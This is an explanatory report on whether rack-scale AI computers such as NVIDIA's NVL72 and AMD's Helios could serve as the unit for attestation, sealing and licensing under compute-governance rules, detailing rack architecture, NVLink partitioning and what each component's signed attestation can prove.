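# Rack-scale AI systems as a unit for attestation and licensing

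## What is a rack-scale AI system, and why treat it as one unit?

A rack-scale AI system is a computer that fills a whole equipment rack and runs as a single machine. The maker packs the rack with dozens of accelerators (chip packages built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's and AMD's graphics processors, or GPUs), joins them with one very fast internal network, and supplies power and liquid cooling to the rack as a whole. Earlier AI systems were mostly servers with eight accelerators each, which the customer or a server company wired together. Large AI companies now buy whole racks. Anyone regulating computing power needs a unit to count, inspect and license, and the rack is a new candidate.

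### What the buyer receives

NVIDIA shipped its first system of this kind, the GB200 NVL72, in 2024. It has 72 Blackwell accelerators and 36 Grace host processors, and NVIDIA advertises that together they act "as a single, massive GPU". Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 accelerators and, according to NVIDIA, is now in full production. AMD's competing rack, Helios, has the same number. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said on a November 2026 earnings call that the first Helios racks were already running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (杨, 2026, *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*). The figure of 72 counts packages. Each Blackwell or Rubin package contains two compute dies (separate pieces of silicon), so each of these NVIDIA racks has 144 compute dies.

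A rack-scale system is a cabinet of trays. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators and two host processors, and nine switch trays, whose chips carry traffic between accelerators. Cartridges of copper cable at the back connect the trays. The rack weighs roughly 4,000 pounds and contains about 1.3 million components. Helios has 18 compute trays and six switch trays.

The network between the trays makes the cabinet one machine. This scale-up network lets each accelerator read and write the others' memory directly, and the accelerators it joins form a scale-up domain. A slower scale-out network links racks into a cluster. AMD lists Helios at up to 260 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth and up to 43 of scale-out bandwidth, a ratio of about six to one. The difference matters because the largest models are spread over many accelerators, which must keep exchanging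 intermediate results.

### Attestation, seals and two kinds of licence

A regulator who wanted to treat a rack as one object would need to know what it contains without relying on the owner's word. Attestation is the existing technique for this. At the factory, the vendor fuses a secret key into a device. A small protected component called the root of trust holds the key, and trust in the rest of the device depends on it. When the device starts, it produces a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running. A verifier, which could be a customer, a vendor's online service or a government, checks the signature and compares the reported values with known good ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this process on NVIDIA's H100, the data-centre accelerator of the generation before Blackwell.

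A signature can be valid even if someone has attached a probe to the board or extracted the key, which is why there is interest in two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure keeps traces of any opening for an inspector to find. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and reacts, for instance by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. According to Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the choice depends on whether the guarantee covers past or future use. Tamper evidence is enough for checking how an owner has used the hardware, since nobody could open a large number of devices unnoticed. A guarantee about future use needs tamper response, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could remove the controls and keep using the hardware.

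"Licence" also has two meanings here. An export licence is a government's permission to ship controlled hardware to a given buyer or country. The United States already requires such licences for advanced AI chips, which it identifies by performance thresholds, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to verify who is using a chip after the sale. An operating licence is a signed, usually expiring permission that the hardware needs to keep running. In one scheme that Ansari cites from the research organisation RAND, an accelerator whose licence lapses drops to 1% of its performance. Ansari classes hardware that enforces its own licence as still requiring research and development.

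### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to combine these pieces is part of work on hardware-enabled governance, which uses functions in the hardware itself to verify or enforce rules about AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They argue for starting with hardware because chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The mechanisms they describe include proof of a chip's location, proof of which accelerators are connected to each other, and operating licences that a chip can check offline.

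Much of this literature starts from the single chip. In the flexHEG design (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure beside a "guarantee processor", a small auxiliary processor that can check rules about the chip's work and sign the results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also allows a variant in which several chips share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne extend that variant in their April 2025 report, which says the enclosure could surround one chip, one circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, many accelerators in a rack, or something larger still, up to an entire data centre. They say an enclosure could match the NVL72's standard rack dimensions, which would make it easier to deploy.

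So the rack was first discussed as one option among several. A rack sealed for governance is a proposal, and no large vendor is known to sell one. Attestation of individual devices is commercially available, but licensing of a whole rack is not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), published three months after Petrie and Aarne's work, still listed designing and manufacturing tamper-proof enclosures for servers, let alone racks, among the open engineering tasks.

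### The levels at which a rule could apply

Counts, licences and inspections need a boundary, as the enclosure does, but these boundaries don't all have to be at the same level.

| Level | What it is | What it makes easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | One accelerator package | The package can carry its own key and a registry can follow it from the factory, but a large site has tens of thousands of them. |
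| Tray | A drawer with a few accelerators and their host processors | Technicians swap whole trays, so a sealed tray fits the way repairs work, but the switches and the cables between trays stay outside the seal. |
| Rack | One cabinet of compute and switch trays | An inspector can find and count cabinets easily, but replacing any tray means opening the unit. |
| Scale-up domain | All accelerators on one fast network | It matches what the hardware can do together, but it has no walls, and an operator may be able to change its extent. |
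| Cluster | Racks joined by the scale-out network | Large training runs happen here, so limits on training fit well, but membership can change whenever the operator reconfigures the network. |
| Site | One building or campus | Outsiders can spot a large one and an authority can cut its power, but it may hold many owners and many kinds of work. |

The two ends of the table, the individual chip and the facility, have the best-developed arguments. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and adopts a regime that uses both levels and does not depend on racks. Inspectors monitor every chip individually, inside approved facilities where someone can cut the power to all the chips from a single point. Satellites help at the facility level, since a facility drawing more than about 10 megawatts needs conspicuous cooling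 equipment.

Its weakness is the gap between the accelerator and the building. Petrie and Aarne observe that an accelerator examined in isolation may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, whatever the larger job is. Inspecting a building reveals little about which accelerators are working together. Advocates of using the rack as the unit have to show that it provides some of this missing information.

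### The case for the rack

One reason to treat the rack as one unit is that a data centre has far fewer racks than accelerators to check. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre built from Vera Rubin NVL72 racks lists 40,000 accelerators, or about 560 racks. Inspectors could check 560 racks against a list in person, but they would probably have to sample the 40,000 accelerators, which sit under liquid-cooling plates. If every rack of a given model leaves the factory with 72 accelerators, inspectors could also calculate the number of accelerators from the number of racks, without opening a tray.

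Size also makes racks harder to smuggle. A smuggler can carry accelerators in luggage, but a cabinet of nearly two tonnes needs freight handling, and a buyer needs liquid cooling to run it. A smuggler could still ship the trays separately, though, and a missing rack is hard to find. Dividing the 100 megawatts among 560 racks gives each about 180 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 100-kilowatt installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside, and that millions of ordinary commercial customers have similar electricity use. A register of racks would have to begin at the factory, because nobody could reconstruct it later from satellite images.

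The internal network gives a stronger reason, specific to racks, for treating the system as one unit. O'Gara and colleagues consider fast communication between accelerators a key requirement for training the most advanced models, and therefore a natural point for verification. One proposal, called "Fixed Set", would allow high-bandwidth links only among a pre-authorised group of chips. Nobody has built that restriction, but the chips in an NVL72 or a Helios already come as a group joined by high-bandwidth links, and this scale-up domain ends at the cabinet wall. A boundary there would enclose the accelerators, their host processors, the switches and the cables between them. Only the slower scale-out traffic and any management connections the rack needs would cross it.

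Putting the whole network behind one seal would also largely remove the need to encrypt the traffic between chips. With a boundary around each chip instead, designers would ideally encrypt everything that leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that doing this for all the scale-up traffic of an H100 would take about 3% of its computing power.

Two companies, NVIDIA and AMD, largely decide what goes into the racks discussed here, so a government that wanted a new security feature in them would mainly have to persuade or compel those two. Other companies also influence the designs. NVIDIA works with more than 80 manufacturing and supply partners on its rack design, AMD's Helios rack follows an open standard developed with Meta, and the server maker HPE plans to ship Helios with its own scale-up switch, designed with Broadcom, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks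 Globally With Juniper Networking*.

Vendors have also begun to describe the rack as a unit. AMD calls it the "fundamental unit of AI compute", in place of the chip or the server. NVIDIA credits its Blackwell NVL72 with making the rack the "primary unit of integration", but in the same article treats the data centre as the unit of compute. Both companies are describing how they engineer and sell performance. The industry's practice of designing and shipping in racks is useful to a regulator, but there are three reasons to suspect that the rack is still a poor unit of control.

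### Three doubts

Racks need repair, and vendors design them to make it quick. A technician can remove a compute or switch tray from a running Helios rack without draining the coolant or disturbing the other 23 trays. NVIDIA also lets operators replace switch trays while a Vera Rubin rack keeps running. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody reopens once it is closed, and they note that the more accelerators it contains, the more likely it is that one will fail. A seal around a whole rack would interrupt the repairs that removable trays are meant to allow.

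Operators will also be able to join racks. NVIDIA has announced the NVL576, which combines eight racks into a single scale-up domain. The fast network in such a system extends beyond a single rack, so the network is a much weaker reason to treat each rack as one unit.

The last doubt is that NVIDIA also offers Rubin accelerators in other forms. They come in groups of four (the NVL4) and eight (the HGX Rubin NVL8), and one of NVIDIA's other rack designs can hold up to 256 of them in the eight-accelerator version. "One rack" on a customs form could therefore mean very different amounts of computing power, and a buyer might avoid a rule about NVL72-style racks by ordering smaller systems.

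Those smaller systems still have substantial computing power. NVIDIA lists 17.5 petaflops (1 petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) for a Rubin accelerator at 8-bit precision, and Petrie and Aarne use 1.98 for an H100. On those numbers, four Rubins match about 35 H100s. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s.

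## How fixed is the number of accelerators in a rack, and who controls the network inside it?

The wiring of an NVL72 rack can connect at most 72 accelerators at full speed, but an operator can run the rack with fewer, split it with software, or buy a version with half as many. An inspector who multiplies the number of racks by 72 therefore gets an upper limit, which is sometimes higher than the actual number of accelerators.

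Control of the internal network is split between NVIDIA, which writes the software that runs it, and the operator, which decides how to configure it. A third company may assemble the rack.

### The parts of an NVL72

NVIDIA has published enough about its 2024 rack, the GB200 NVL72, for outsiders to check the numbers. The rack has the same tray arrangement as the Vera Rubin rack, and each of its switch trays holds two switch chips. The copper cabling at the back, called the backplane, carries NVLink, NVIDIA's own scale-up link.

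NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) describes this backplane as passive, meaning it has wires and connectors but no chips. Software can't rewire it, so someone would have to physically work on the rack to connect a port to a different place.

Every compute and switch tray also has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that runs independently of the tray's main processors. Staff use it to monitor, restart and update the tray remotely. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* lists six networks that connect to the trays from outside the NVLink fabric. One carries the scale-out traffic between racks, one connects to the customer's wider network and storage, and one is an optional connection for debugging. The other three are management networks, one each for the compute trays, the management controllers and NVLink.

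The NVLink management network uses two ordinary Ethernet ports on each switch tray, the second only as a backup. An operator uses them to reach the software that controls the fast NVLink network. A seal around the whole rack would therefore need openings for several kinds of management traffic, including one that gives access to the controls of the network the seal is supposed to protect.

### Why the number is 72

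Each Blackwell accelerator has 18 NVLink ports, and each port carries 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. That gives the accelerator 1.8 terabytes per second in total. On the switch side, NVIDIA lists 144 ports per tray, or 72 for each of the two chips. The totals match exactly:

- Nine switch trays with 144 ports each have 1,296 ports.
- Seventy-two accelerators with 18 ports each also have 1,296 ports.

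The rack has 18 switch chips and each accelerator has 18 links, so every accelerator can have one link to every chip. Each chip then uses its 72 ports to connect to the 72 accelerators, one port per accelerator. Any accelerator can reach any other through a single switch chip, and all of them get the same bandwidth.

A 73rd accelerator would raise the requirement to 1,314 ports, 18 more than the rack has. Connecting it would mean removing some of the other accelerators' links, and the backplane has no position for it anyway. Larger groups need a second layer of switches. In a forum thread about its article *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 Delivers Trillion-Parameter LLM Training and Real-Time Inference*, NVIDIA told a reader that one option was to use some of the ports as uplinks to such a layer. The reader calculated that 72 accelerators would then need 18 first-layer switch trays, twice as many as an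 NVL72 contains.

NVIDIA kept the limit when it doubled the number of switch chips. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has four chips in each switch tray and twice as many links per accelerator, but each chip still has one port per accelerator.

NVIDIA has changed the published NVLink bandwidth of that rack but not its number of accelerators. Its original technical article listed 3.6 terabytes per second for each Rubin accelerator. Its current product page lists 3 terabytes per second, a sixth less, and 216 terabytes per second for the whole rack. A regulator who defined a class of racks by internal bandwidth would have had to revise the entry for this one.

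| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18, with four accelerators each | 18, with four accelerators each | 18, with four accelerators each |
| Host processors | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per accelerator | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s (earlier 3.6) | about 3.6 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth per rack | 130 TB/s | 216 TB/s (earlier about 260) | up to 260 TB/s |

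Helios reaches the same count of accelerators with fewer switch trays. Its 260 terabytes per second works out to about 3.6 for each of its 72 MI455X accelerators, or about 43 for each of its six switch trays. In its solution brief, AMD calls the internal network "single-switch-hop" and "multi-plane", meaning that traffic between accelerators passes through only one switch and that several parallel networks connect them. Like NVIDIA's design, this one limits the number of accelerators because each needs a port on every plane. The brief gives no port counts, so an outsider can't calculate from it whether Helios has ports to spare.

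### Is Helios shipping?

Reports from 2026 about AMD's Helios can look contradictory because they describe different stages. In July, The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) reported that shipments would begin by the end of the third quarter. At about the same time, AMD wrote that OpenAI expected to bring Helios online starting in the fourth quarter.

AMD then shipped MI455X accelerators in volume during the third quarter, as 杨 reported from the November earnings call, and the five customers named earlier had racks running by then. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions as Helios moves its AI business* (Hsiao, 2026) also reported the first revenue from Helios systems. Lenovo, HPE, Dell and Supermicro were due to start delivering their own Helios systems in the fourth quarter. So Helios is a commercial product at the start of its ramp, and several companies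 are about to sell it.

### What an operator can change

The 72 in NVL72 is the number of accelerators on one NVLink network, and they need not all be in one rack. NVIDIA's documentation for the GB200 generation includes an NVL36, with 36 accelerators in one rack, and a version of the NVL72 that spreads its 72 accelerators over two racks. An inspector who assumed 72 accelerators per rack would count 144 in the two-rack version, twice the true number, so a register would have to record the exact configuration.

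The type of accelerator can vary too. Peddie (2026) reports in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* that AMD now has a second option for Helios, the MI450X, which has less memory but keeps the rack's throughput. AMD (2026) warns in the footnotes to its launch announcement that system manufacturers may vary configurations. "One Helios rack" therefore doesn't fully describe what a customer has bought, even if the rack has the expected number of accelerators.

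Racks also run with some accelerators missing or broken. NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin rack to keep working when partly full, and its management software can bring standby capacity into use when a component looks likely to fail. On the GB200 NVL72, the switch software lists the currently healthy accelerators, up to 72. NVIDIA's instructions give settings for groups of 72, 68 and 64 accelerators. A rack has 68 left after losing one compute tray and 64 after losing two.

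The number of working accelerators and the number installed can therefore both fall below 72 for innocent reasons. If a regulator finds 68, the missing four could be in a repair shop or in somebody else's server, and the switch's list can't show which. The regulator would need a record of where each removed tray went.

Repairs change the parts in a rack but not the number of accelerators it is built to hold. A technician has to take a Vera Rubin compute tray offline to work on it, but the other trays can keep running. NVIDIA says a tray takes about five minutes to assemble, down from more than an hour and a half for Blackwell. If a switch tray goes offline, the software sends traffic through the others. Assuming the links are spread evenly over nine switch trays, each accelerator would lose a ninth of its bandwidth but stay connected to all the other accelerators. Because trays are this easy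 to replace, a rack may have few of its original parts left by the time an inspector sees it.

Customers also choose some of the parts. NVIDIA names its own ConnectX-7 as the typical card for the scale-out network in its Grace-Blackwell documentation, but Amazon uses network cards of its own design in its NVL72 systems. This choice doesn't change the number of accelerators, but it affects who can vouch for the rack, because Amazon both makes the scale-out card and operates the rack.

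### Splitting a rack by software

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* contains the commands for dividing one rack's fast network in two. At the start, all the healthy accelerators belong to a default partition. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The administrator logs in to the leader switch, usually the first in the rack, and deletes the default partition.
2. The administrator creates two new partitions, both empty.
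3. A command assigns one accelerator to a partition. The administrator repeats it 72 times, usually with a script, until each partition has 36.
4. The administrator resets the accelerators or reboots the compute trays so that they pick up the change.

Dividing a rack's NVLink network in half stops accelerators in one half from reaching the other over NVLink. Cloud companies use this to separate customers who share a rack. Making the change interrupts running work, so NVIDIA advises setting aside a maintenance window.

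An operator can use these commands to divide a rack into many small partitions, in almost any combination of trays. But an accelerator can belong to only one partition at a time, and a partition can't extend beyond the NVLink network that the cables define.

Partitions hardly matter to a regulator who wants to know how much computing power a site has, because the rack still has 72 accelerators. The two halves of a partitioned rack may still be able to exchange data over the slower scale-out network, because NVLink partitioning doesn't isolate any other network. Partitions matter more for a rule about how many accelerators can work closely together. If a government licensed a customer to use groups of no more than 36, an operator could comply by splitting a full rack. The operator could undo the split in the next maintenance window with the same commands, so a physical NVL36 would be a stronger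 guarantee than half of an NVL72.

Partitions also complicate inspection. After a partition changes on the switch, the accelerators report a group number that doesn't match the switch's record until the reset. An inspector would have to query both the accelerators and the switch, and repeat the queries later, because the results show only the current configuration.

The administrator can assign an accelerator to a partition by its unique identifier or by its position in the rack. If it is assigned by position, a replacement would presumably take its place in the partition, which is convenient for the technician. But a rule about specific, registered accelerators would need the identifier.

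### Which software runs the network

NVIDIA's switch trays come with its switch operating system, NVOS, installed at the factory. NVOS includes the programs that make the accelerators behave as one machine. The subnet manager maps the connections, gives every port an address, and calculates the routes that the switch chips will use. The fabric manager works with the drivers on the compute trays to set up the accelerators and form one shared memory network. Administrators and outside management systems give instructions through a controller called NMX-C, which manages both programs.

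Every switch tray has this software, but NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* describes a set-up in which only the leader tray runs the controller. NVIDIA's user guide lists a controller active on several trays as a fault to troubleshoot.

Some of the control sits outside the switches, so a verifier who examined only the switches would miss it. For accelerators in different compute trays to share memory, those trays must run a service called IMEX, which lets each tray locate the others' memory. The data travels over NVLink, but IMEX sends its own messages over ordinary Ethernet. The operator installs IMEX and the accelerator driver on every compute tray and writes a file listing the addresses of the trays that may take part. NVIDIA notes that this setting, together with job-scheduling software, often separates customers well enough without any NVLink partition.

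### Is the network "vendor-managed"?

The phrase is accurate for the code, since NVIDIA writes the switch software and very probably signs the switch's firmware. According to NVIDIA's manual for the switch's management controller, firmware updates for the switch chips and most other parts of the tray pass through roots of trust. The only listed exception is a type of small programmable logic chip, which the controller updates directly. Switch parts attest to their firmware using keys that NVIDIA's own certificate authority certifies.

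The operator manages the network inside the rack day to day. NVIDIA defines any partition other than the default as one that an administrator creates and manages. According to NVIDIA's NVOS manual, the operator's settings persist through reboots and software upgrades, and only a factory reset clears them. The partitioning procedure does not require NVIDIA's approval or a connection to NVIDIA.

Operators don't have to use NVIDIA's higher-level tools. NVIDIA offers cloud companies a program, NCX Infra Controller, that creates partitions and prepares machines for new customers, but describes it as optional. Other companies can connect their own software to the NVLink controller. Netris, which makes network software for AI data centres, documents such a connection in *NVIDIA NMX-C (NVLink) Integration*.

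In a cloud, a third party, the tenant, rents the accelerators. NVIDIA's optional program can lock tenants out of the management controllers and record what software each machine started with. So a tenant may have no control over the network, while the cloud company has a great deal. The network is better described as "vendor-supplied and operator-run" than as "vendor-managed".

What a government could ask for depends on this distinction. If the firmware checks are sound, an operator can choose only among the options that NVIDIA's software offers. NVIDIA could write a version that changes a partition only with a signed permission, which is roughly what the "Fixed Set" proposal of O'Gara and colleagues would need. But operators install the updates themselves, and NVIDIA directs them to the rack's manufacturer for the latest version and the instructions. A government could not assume that racks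 already in use would receive the new version, so it would have to require the update, check that operators had installed it, and stop them from going back to an older one.

In its solution brief for Helios, AMD promises software for managing racks and clusters but does not identify who signs or runs the software for the internal network. That may depend on which company built the rack.

### Proprietary links and open standards

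NVIDIA owns NVLink, designs the switch chips and writes their software. AMD chose open standards for Helios. Its accelerators communicate through UALink, an industry standard for links between accelerators, which Helios runs over ordinary Ethernet technology. Its trays follow Open Rack Wide, a rack format from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs.

AMD presents Helios as a blueprint for other companies to "build, customize, buy". Server makers can develop their own products from it, and the largest cloud companies can adapt it to their buildings as long as they keep the common rack-level specifications. Everyone else can buy a finished rack from one of AMD's partners.

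For governance, NVIDIA's approach has the advantage of a single point of contact. If NVIDIA added a security check to its switch software, the check would reach every new NVL72, whichever company assembled it. The weakness is that everyone else would have to trust NVIDIA's account of how the check works, and a rival government might refuse to.

With open standards, more than one company can supply the switches, as HPE is already doing for Helios. A government would have to persuade each supplier or get a security requirement into the standard. That would take longer, but outside engineers could then read the requirement and test different companies' products against it. An open standard for how parts connect does not settle who signs the firmware or who may change the configuration, so those requirements would have to be written separately.

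NVIDIA has also begun to publish more of its rack design. *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the company contributed key designs for the Vera Rubin rack and compute tray at the Open Compute Project's annual summit in October 2026. A new version of its rack architecture, MGX 1.2, adds open components for liquid cooling and for connections within the rack, along with standard power parts and modular input/output bays. NVIDIA's Joe DeLaere said the purpose was speed, because the industry's bottleneck was how fast the world could manufacture and deploy AI data centres.

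The contribution makes the cabinet and the compute tray more open, but it does not make NVLink an open standard like UALink, so NVIDIA still controls the fast network. Publishing the rack's dimensions and connectors should make it easier to develop a seal or sensor that fits. It should also make it easier for more companies to build racks, which would give a regulator more factories to monitor.

### Who could answer for the whole rack?

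Neither NVIDIA nor AMD has to assemble the racks that carry its accelerators. NVIDIA's manufacturing partners include Taiwan's leading server makers. AMD acquired the server maker ZT Systems and, according to a headline on AMD's investor site, sold ZT's data-centre manufacturing business to Sanmina. A Helios rack from HPE combines AMD's processors with HPE's own switch, and the customer might install it in someone else's building.

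The accelerator vendor is the easiest company to regulate, and it knows which accelerators it made. But it may never see the finished rack, and it can't know on its own whether an assembler put 72 accelerators in one cabinet or 36 in each of two.

The assembler is in the best position to describe the new rack because it installs the trays, connects them and tests the complete system before delivery. A law could require it to sign a rack manifest at that point, listing each component's identity and position. The open designs don't prevent this, but the assembler's knowledge ends at delivery, and a few repairs could make the list wrong within a year.

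After delivery, only the operator can know about every replaced tray and changed partition. It also has the strongest reason to hide an unauthorised change. A regulator could accept the operator's reports on routine matters but would want another source to check them against, such as the vendor's record of replacement parts.

It makes sense to divide responsibility by event. The vendor would be responsible for the identity of each accelerator and for the firmware it signs, the assembler for the contents of the rack at delivery, and the operator for everything that happens later. Each would sign its own part of the record, so a false entry could be traced to whoever signed it.

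That division depends on the three being separate companies, which may not be true for the largest buyers. A cloud company that adapts the Helios blueprint for its own data centres can specify the rack, choose the contractor that assembles it, supply some of the parts and operate it for years. Of the companies whose signatures appear in that rack's record, the accelerator vendor could be the only one outside the operator's influence.

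## What can each part of a rack prove about itself today?

Each accelerator, switch tray and network card in an NVIDIA rack can produce a signed report that shows who made it and which firmware it is running. Many server processors can do something similar for the software they protect. The main purpose so far has been to let customers check a machine before trusting it with confidential data. Each report covers only one device, so an inspector would need more than a hundred to cover a rack. AMD advertises comparable features for Helios but describes them only briefly.

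### One attestation, step by step

The procedure is much the same for every device:

1. The verifier picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The device gathers its measurements. Most are hashes, short strings that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the firmware gives a completely different hash.
3. The root of trust signs the measurements and the nonce together, using a private key that only it can read.
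4. The device supplies a chain of certificates, which links its key to the maker's root certificate. The verifier checks each link and asks the maker whether it has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that the maker published for that firmware.
6. If everything matches, the device passes.

The nonce stops an operator from saving a good report and presenting it again after changing the firmware, because the old report would contain the wrong nonce. The certificates show who made the device, and comparing its report with the reference values shows what state it was in, so a genuine accelerator with altered firmware would pass the certificate check but fail the comparison.

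Most parts of an NVIDIA rack use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) for this exchange. SPDM is a standard from the industry group DMTF that defines how to ask a device for its certificates and signed measurements. The report from an NVIDIA accelerator is an SPDM message.

### The accelerator

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service describes a cloud service that compares an accelerator's evidence with trusted values and returns a signed result. The trusted values come from a second NVIDIA service, which stores files called reference integrity manifests. NVIDIA generates these manifests whenever it builds a new driver or a new version of the accelerator's built-in firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the manifest service, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the hardware's state at start-up and during operation, and the low-level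 code that the driver loads onto the accelerator.

Intel (2026) gives a worked example with Blackwell accelerators. Software on the server gets the evidence from NVIDIA's driver and sends it to Intel's verification service, which forwards it to NVIDIA and returns NVIDIA's answer. The sample result lists each accelerator's model, unique identifier, and driver and firmware versions. It also shows that the nonce and measurements matched and that debugging functions were off. Intel accepts at most eight accelerators per request, so 72 accelerators would need at least nine requests.

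In Intel's sample, the accelerator's own certificate expires in the year 9999, which in practice means never, but the certificates for the two manifests expire in October and December 2027. Under version 2.0 of *GPU Claims*, NVIDIA's list of what a result can contain, a manifest is valid only if its certificate has not expired. A rack could still be running well after 2027, so a regulator would depend on NVIDIA to keep issuing manifests for old accelerators.

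NVIDIA's "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the accelerator, according to a reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". A user testing a Hopper accelerator, the H100's generation, had modified the driver on the host and loaded it, and the check still passed. An operator could therefore change the software that controls an accelerator from the host without affecting the accelerator's result.

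An accelerator can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. On some Hopper accelerators, a diagnostic procedure permanently disables faulty memory channels by programming fuses in the chip. This changes the hardware measurements, and NVIDIA warns that older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate. A regulator would therefore have to investigate failures before treating them as violations.

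The verdict also has no automatic effect on the accelerator. In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, an accelerator can't take work until the user or the software managing the machines sets it to "ready". Outside that mode, this step isn't required. An operating licence would need hardware that acted on the verdict automatically.

### The switch tray

A switch tray produces several reports because it contains several chips with their own firmware. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the attesting parts of a GB200 NVL72 switch tray. Most have an external root of trust, a separate security chip that measures and attests to the part beside it. The exception is the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a standard security chip that records hashes as a computer starts up. A TPM quote is a signed copy of those records.

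| Part of the tray | What its evidence covers | Protocol | Where to collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | The controller's firmware | SPDM 1.1 | Management controller or switch operating system |
| FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits | The file that configures the circuits | SPDM 1.1 | Management controller or switch operating system |
| Boot firmware of the tray's processor | The first software the processor runs, known as UEFI | SPDM 1.1 | Management controller or switch operating system |
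| Two NVSwitch chips | The firmware of each chip | SPDM 1.1 | Management controller or switch operating system |
| TPM | The programs that start the switch operating system, and some UEFI settings | TPM quote | Switch operating system only |

The two switch chips report separately, so each switch tray produces five SPDM reports and one TPM quote. A rack has nine switch trays, which makes 54 signed reports. The 72 accelerators add one each, for a total of 126, not counting any host processors or network cards.

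Each part with an external root of trust keeps two copies of its firmware. The root of trust measures its own firmware and both of these copies. If an operator kept an altered version in the spare copy, planning to switch to it after the inspection, the first report would therefore show a mismatch.

NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* directs the verifier to signed files of reference values in a standard format called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). NVIDIA supplies one file with each of the tray's three update packages. The verifier extracts the values with an open-source tool and compares them with the tray's reports, skipping any measurement that has no reference value.

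NVIDIA leaves serial numbers out of its reference-value files because the numbers differ from tray to tray. Two trays with the same firmware will match the reference values equally well, even if one came from another rack. A regulator could detect the swap only if it had recorded which keys belonged to the original tray.

There is less evidence for the switch operating system, NVOS. The TPM stores its start-up records in numbered registers. The December 2025 version of NVIDIA's documentation lists eight of them but gives reference values for only two (NVIDIA, 2025). Register 0 covers the core boot firmware, and register 7 covers the secure-boot policy. Register 4, which covers the programs that load NVOS, has no published reference value. Secure boot blocks start-up software that lacks an approved signature, so register 7 gives some indirect assurance. For a direct comparison, the verifier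 would have to record register 4 on a tray it already trusted.

This gap affects the part of NVOS that runs the NVLink network. The list of attesting parts also has no entry for partition settings, so a tray could pass every check whether the operator had left the rack's 72 accelerators in one group or split them into small ones. If an inspector requested the partition settings separately, the answer would come from software that can't be fully identified from the published values.

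### Host processors and network cards

The host processor can fill part of the gap left by the modified driver. Many recent server processors can run a confidential virtual machine, which is a trusted execution environment for a whole operating system. The processor signs a report about the virtual machine's software, which can include the accelerator's driver. In Intel's combined procedure, the client collects one report about the virtual machine and another about the accelerator. Intel checks the first, NVIDIA checks the second, and the customer receives both answers in one signed result.

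AMD's server processors have an equivalent. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* explains that on Amazon's dedicated hosts, the processor signs with a key unique to that chip. The verifier traces the key's certificate back to AMD. A regulator could use such a key to recognise an individual processor, much as it could use an accelerator's identifier.

These procedures don't transfer directly to an NVL72, whose host processors are NVIDIA's own Grace or Vera chips. They also cover only the virtual machine that requests the report, and an operator can run other software on the same server outside that virtual machine.

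Network cards have some of the most detailed public documentation. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* defines 20 measurements for the ConnectX-9 card, excluding reserved entries, 16 of which have reference values. The measurements include hashes of the card's firmware and configuration, version numbers, and the status of debug tokens, which give engineers access to special functions. The reference value for the token status has every bit set to zero, so a card with a debug token in use would fail the comparison.

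NVIDIA publishes reference files for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 network devices. A verifier would need keys and reference values from Amazon for the cards that Amazon designs itself.

### How much depends on NVIDIA

NVIDIA has two separate roles in these checks. It certifies that a device's key is genuine, and it decides which firmware measurements count as good. NVIDIA describes itself in both roles for its networking products and says that this allows others to build their own verifiers. A government could therefore use its own computers to compare a device's measurements with the ones NVIDIA has approved. But it couldn't replace NVIDIA's certificates with its own, because NVIDIA does not support third-party attestation certificates on its external roots of trust (NVIDIA, 2026).

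IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes a public NVIDIA web service that lists reference values for accelerator drivers, accelerator firmware, network cards and switches. A regulator could download these values and keep copies. It would still need NVIDIA's current list of revoked certificates, since a saved copy wouldn't show recent revocations.

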